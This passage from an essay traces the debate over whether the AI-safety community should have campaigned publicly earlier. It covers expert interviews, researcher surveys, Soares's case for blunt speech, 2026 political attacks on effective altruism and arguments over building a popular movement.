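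The argument that caution wasted valuable time is probably stronger for some audiences than for others. AI researchers would have listened to careful arguments, since many did in Puerto Rico in 2015 and in Karnofsky's conversations a year later. Some policymakers could have been reached too. Jason Matheny, who was worried about existential risk, co-chaired the task force that wrote the US government's AI strategic plan in 2016, and in January 2019 he became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The argument is weakest for the general public. Even Holly Elmore, who became one of the strongest advocates of public campaigning, wrote in 2023 that working within institutions had been the only workable approach until that year. She also acknowledged that when the community was smaller and its ideas more fringe, outsiders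 may have held one member's conduct against everyone.

Some defenders went further and said that the quiet years had succeeded. "I reject the premise", one commenter replied to the 2023 post. Leading researchers and laboratories now took extinction risk seriously, the Center for AI Safety had collected credible signatories for its public statement, and the British government was spending millions on AI safety. The commenter said all of this was "obviously because of the 20 years of groundwork" by the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

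The point about groundwork has some merit, since the signatories and the British officials needed people to turn to. But that groundwork included Bostrom's book, FLI's open letter and Yudkowsky's novel, so its success is not a reason to have done less public outreach. ChatGPT also let people see for themselves what AI could do, which might have brought some attention even to a community that had laid no groundwork.

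A different commenter defended restraint itself. He argued that people on LessWrong tend to get excited about exotic ideas in decision theory and the philosophy of mind, which are harder to defend than the simple case that very capable AI could be dangerous. He concluded that more popular writing from them would have done more harm than good. This plain form of the worry about poisoning the well is plausible, but it is about who should speak, and the community could have addressed it by recruiting better communicators.

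### A preference for research and private influence

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean, who worked for the research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He used a standard list of questions, which changed somewhat over time. One was whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes, and he gave no list of mistakes to choose from.

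| Mistake | Respondents who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into being | 5 |
| Pushing views that are too extreme or weird | 4 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Underestimating public outreach and policy | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |

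Three of the people McLean interviewed named neglect of outreach and policy as a mistake, and four thought that some voices were putting people off. These are minimum figures, because respondents who did not mention a mistake may still have agreed that it was one. McLean chose people partly for diversity of opinion and partly because he could track them down, and nobody he approached at MIRI was available. He also interviewed them after ChatGPT's release, when it was much easier to see that public attention had been coming. The interviews show that neglect of the public was a recognised complaint inside the field, but far from the main one.

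The respondents' explanations are more informative than the count. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments among rationalists and little faith that people could solve coordination problems. Elmore suspected motivated reasoning. She thought people in AI safety wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. She also condemned the hope of solving the problem through "elite shady back-room deals". Ben Cottier said the community should have been better prepared for the "reckoning moment" when the risk became mainstream.

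In her writing that year, Elmore distinguished between an "inside game" of working within the institutions you want to change and an "outside game" of pressuring them from outside. She had come from animal advocacy, where companies are readier to deal with moderate reformers when radicals are picketing them. If AI works the same way, extreme campaigners would make moderates more welcome rather than poison the well for them. Protest was still unfamiliar enough in September 2023 that jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* to help him decide what to think of it.

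Grace noticed a double standard. In technical alignment, she wrote, "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", but people dismissed slowing AI down as soon as they saw an obstacle. One obstacle they saw was that it might alienate AI researchers. Grace quoted the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected that a campaign to slow research through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She replied that many of those researchers already thought AI was a serious danger, and that if the safety community could not risk offending them, someone outside it could campaign instead.

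Grace also addressed the fear of bad laws, arguing that regulators who don't understand AI could still slow it down, since ignorant rules unintentionally slow things down every day. This argument works if slowing AI is the goal, but it would not have persuaded Karnofsky in 2016, because he saw little to gain from slowing the AI of the time. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that slowing AI became a far more popular position in the community after Grace's essay.

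MIRI made the most striking change of course. Having cut its public outreach in 2013, it announced in early 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It gave several reasons:

- MIRI had concluded by the end of 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and it did not expect the wider field to solve alignment in time.
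- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected.
- Policymakers and the general public had reacted better than it expected. A March 2023 article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and at a Senate forum that year Chuck Schumer asked each participant for the probability of a doomsday scenario.

MIRI still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than anything else it knew of. At least one person there disagreed, arguing that research remained MIRI's real strength. MIRI said it had earlier put more hope in a technical solution because the difficulties of an international agreement were so obvious. This supports the charge that the field undervalued politics, but gives little support to the charge that it did so for fear of making a bad first impression.

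The field's stated priorities have since moved in the same direction. AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 ranked advocacy, policy and governance highest, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Its writer, who runs a think tank that does such work and acknowledges the conflict of interest, wants people to judge governance work "by minds moved, not by clever papers".

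### Guarded speech

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, called talking to policymakers without telling them what one believes "useless at best", because it draws attention away from the real problem, and "harmful at worst", because listeners can tell that something is missing. He described a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought it could start in as little as three years.

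Soares's main example was SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say much more explicitly that AI might cause extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a milder form. Soares noticed that politicians such as J.D. Vance were describing AI regulation as a way for big technology companies to protect themselves from competitors. He asked why people who really believed that everyone might die would propose annual reports. On this view, caution can itself poison the well, because an audience that hears a small request justified by a vague danger may suspect a hidden motive.

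Soares admitted that he and his friend had each read the same events as support for what they already thought. His newer evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. People with a distant personal connection to them also responded well. But few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction answered, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. A reader who agrees to look at a whole book is also a friendlier audience than a committee considering a bill. The endorsements show that a blunt case doesn't always repel serious people, but they don't measure how often it does.

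People who are guarded may also make others more guarded. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a conversation between habryka and OliviaJ, prompted by the AI company Conjecture's accusation that many people in alignment were lying. In it, OliviaJ agreed that when people hide their full beliefs, it becomes harder for others to be honest. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger similarly complained to McLean that the field was too scared of phrases like "AI might take over".

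Several people who liked Soares's advice wanted to limit it. One commenter agreed that people should state their beliefs without embarrassment, but pointed out that they need not believe everyone will die, and was not convinced that they should always share their concerns. Another warned against treating a contentious claim as obvious, because listeners will wonder whether you think they are idiots. The best wording may also depend on the audience. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits the campaign group ControlAI with using the extinction argument to win public support from over a hundred parliamentarians, but considers that argument the wrong way to get the general public to act.

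Soares's friend was impressed by the endorsements and said they did not quite fit the friend's view of what people in Washington would accept, but was still not sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. In a footnote, Soares recorded the objection that courage might not have worked in 2023, because "all we have actually observed is courage working in 2025".

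## What happened after AI risk became a public cause

Since 2023 AI risk has had the kind of publicity that advocates of caution worried about, so their predictions can be compared with events, though only roughly. The attention came after a decade of groundwork, when anyone could try ChatGPT, so a friendly reception in 2023 does not show that the same message would have been well received in 2013. A hostile reception would have been stronger evidence, because it would have come despite these favourable conditions.

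### AI researchers

In 2016 Karnofsky feared that alarming coverage would lead to premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed the regulation would then resent any talk of the risks. The best evidence on what researchers think is a survey that AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among people who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, which took place after AI risk had been in the news for a year or more. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of nearly all its power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

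Publicity does not seem to have changed these opinions much. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The 2024 figure is at or just above the top of that range, and wording alone could explain the difference.

Some participants disliked the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern. Van Erven's complaint is a good reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts. It matters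 less for judging whether researchers were hostile to the subject, since someone who thought it was nonsense probably wouldn't have answered 10%, though such people may have been less likely to respond at all.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote online that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), one of the posts reached 24 million views, and others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI followed with their own warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported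 a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's prediction, because some American states had already passed laws on advanced AI by then. But those laws mostly require companies to publish plans, report incidents and submit to audits. Nobody yet knows how researchers would react to the crude restrictions he had in mind.

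### People who work on present harms

Hostility did come from people who wanted more attention for the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. Lennard (2026) made a similar complaint in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that talk of apocalypse encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich.

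Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

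The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
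| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. The only drop was in how much present harms would matter. It narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third and largest study.

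Reading about extinction probably does not make people care less about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. The experiments can't settle the larger complaint, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the damage is real. She said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised policymakers and undermined their response when the effects of AI on civil rights needed more attention.

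### A sceptical journalist changes his mind

An older version of the distraction complaint concerned effective altruism itself. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to the movement's main conference expecting to hear about mosquito nets and farm animals. Most conversations were about AI, and the main panel included Bostrom, Soares, Russell and Musk. Matthews wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist was drawing the movement away from the world's poorest people. Most of the effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad. The conference had been on the record for journalists, but the organisers changed that rule for every later event because of his reporting.

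Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews called it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He now puts much more trust in the people he had doubted, and considers their stranger predictions even when he remains sceptical. He says he changed his mind because AI improved quickly and several people he had met in 2015 went on to do important work on it.

His account also suggests why he was not persuaded at first. He had a bias against anything that sounded like futurism, and he assumed that if the danger were serious, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it, as climate scientists had about climate change. Such a statement might have persuaded him, and a more careful presentation at the conference could not have supplied one, so his case supports reaching out to researchers before journalists.

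Matthews is only one journalist, and an unusual one. He already liked effective altruism, and he now works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Writers who still think worrying about AI risk is silly have no reason to publish a retraction. Eleven years is also a long time to wait for one. In Cotton-Barratt's example, eight years of lost goodwill were enough to cancel the benefits of a publicity stunt. Still, Matthews's case is evidence against the idea that a bad first impression permanently stops a person from listening, whatever happens afterwards.

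### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 senior American officials began to attack effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, an under secretary, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. The administration feared losing ground to China and upsetting a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Effective altruists were also an easy target because 70% leaned left in a 2024 survey, and most were white, male and highly educated.

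Events gave some support to those who had urged caution, because opponents could now dismiss a warning about AI by labeling the people who gave it effective altruists. Clumsy outreach was only part of the reason. A quieter approach to AI risk would not have changed the fact that many effective altruists work at the leading AI companies. Nor would it have prevented the damage the movement's name had already suffered from its ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and donor whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023.

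The label did not make fear of AI a fringe view. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they suggest that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. A single poll can't show that the attacks backfired, particularly one from the same month as Coxon's resignation.

Concern also crossed party lines. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left endorsed a declaration calling for human control of AI and accountable companies. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that such allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

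Trump himself rejected an international slowdown, but on September 29, within weeks of his officials' attacks, he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies. Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Some states went further by passing laws. California's law on safety plans and incident reports came into force in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

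All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures, while the Republican White House preferred promises, so the parties seem to disagree more about the remedy than about whether there is a problem. An official can despise effective altruists and still want an auditor inside OpenAI. But their damaged reputation may lead to worse rules later if officials refuse advice from the people who have studied the subject longest.

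### Whether to build a popular movement

By 2026 some AI-safety groups were actively recruiting the public. FLI had funded 30 media projects, and ControlAI had paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 in total for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. The old disagreement about outreach is now about whether recruiting the public this way is wise.

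During the first rush of attention to AI risk in 2023, a researcher in the field worried that the campaign had succeeded too early. If AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms, and the politicians who had warned of extinction would look foolish just as the real danger approached. The researcher advised people to say plainly that nobody knew the date, and to stay on good terms with those who worked on present harms. One reply was that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would think the warnings silly. A sceptic of that reply expected that many would, because people who benefit from a technology for years without disaster come to think it safe.

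The argument would fail if AI took decades and leaders stayed attentive anyway. So far, Christiano and others have instead come to expect the danger sooner. But the worry applies more strongly to Coxon's warning than to the 2023 warnings, because he mentioned the end of the decade and opponents will quote him if 2031 arrives without a catastrophe.

Other sceptics of a mass movement point to Muehlhauser's histories of cryonics and nanotechnology. The comparison has weakened over time. Cryobiologists tried to keep cryonicists out of their societies, but most of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey wanted more safety research. The comparison would be much stronger if the big AI conferences started turning safety researchers away.

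Leicht made the most detailed case against a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025. It begins with the problem that useful AI policies keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed threshold of computing power, would by then have been demanding something unworkable. Small groups of experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but supporters of a mass movement tend to see a change of goal as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, whereas nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

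Leicht expected other causes to take over such a movement, because jobs, the environment and dislike of big technology companies are easier to rally people around. He also feared that it would undermine the support that already existed. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he thought they did so because opposition to it looked spontaneous. If AI-safety funders had organised that opposition, their opponents could have called it fake. He agreed with Elmore that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, but only if the public can tell the two apart, which is difficult when both get their money from the same donors. He preferred narrow groups with a constituency of their own, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with work on child sexual abuse material.

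Some of this has happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. Leicht's case would be much weaker if a large movement adapted its demands to changing technology without splitting, and if policymakers kept listening to the experts while it grew.

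Grace has continued to argue the other side. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), she wrote that involving the public "is not very dangerous", although some people around her treated the public as a "wild and crazy god" that one might awaken. She considered the stakes of regulating AI too much to be minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and still thought that bad rules would mostly just slow AI down. She also doubted that a halt to AI development would last an extremely long time, and compared the fear of this to a man on fire refusing to be put out in case he can never get warm again.

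Her argument depends on the direction of public pressure. A popular demand to beat China, or a law that drove development towards less careful companies, would make the danger worse. Karnofsky had warned of this outcome when he described audiences who believe only that AI is powerful. A few such cases would count heavily against her argument, but clumsy laws that only delayed a product would not.

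Advocates of a broader coalition accept much of Leicht's description but draw the opposite conclusion. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so campaigners may need allies to get the issue into legislation at all. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects Congress to act on AI regardless, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape the result. AI companies intend to be among them. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy and Sherman want campaigners to start with jobs, children and data centres, and to present extinction as a further consequence of the same unaccountable power.

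The argument intensified in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly written about extinction and posted in the online forum of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric. Transformer suggests that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism have produced little violence against oil executives. One attack is too little evidence for either view, but a few more would make any campaign about extinction harder to defend.

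The coalition's advocates would be proved wrong if Congress passed a popular AI law about jobs or children, everyone declared victory, and extinction dropped off the agenda. Data centres may provide an earlier test. A week after Coxon's resignation, the campaign strategist Chris Rose urged politicians to respond to the companies' talk of a pause by halting data-centre construction (*A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, 2026). Leicht doubts that such moratoriums are good policy. But a halt would slow AI, as many people who fear extinction want, even if most of the halt's supporters joined because of construction near their homes.
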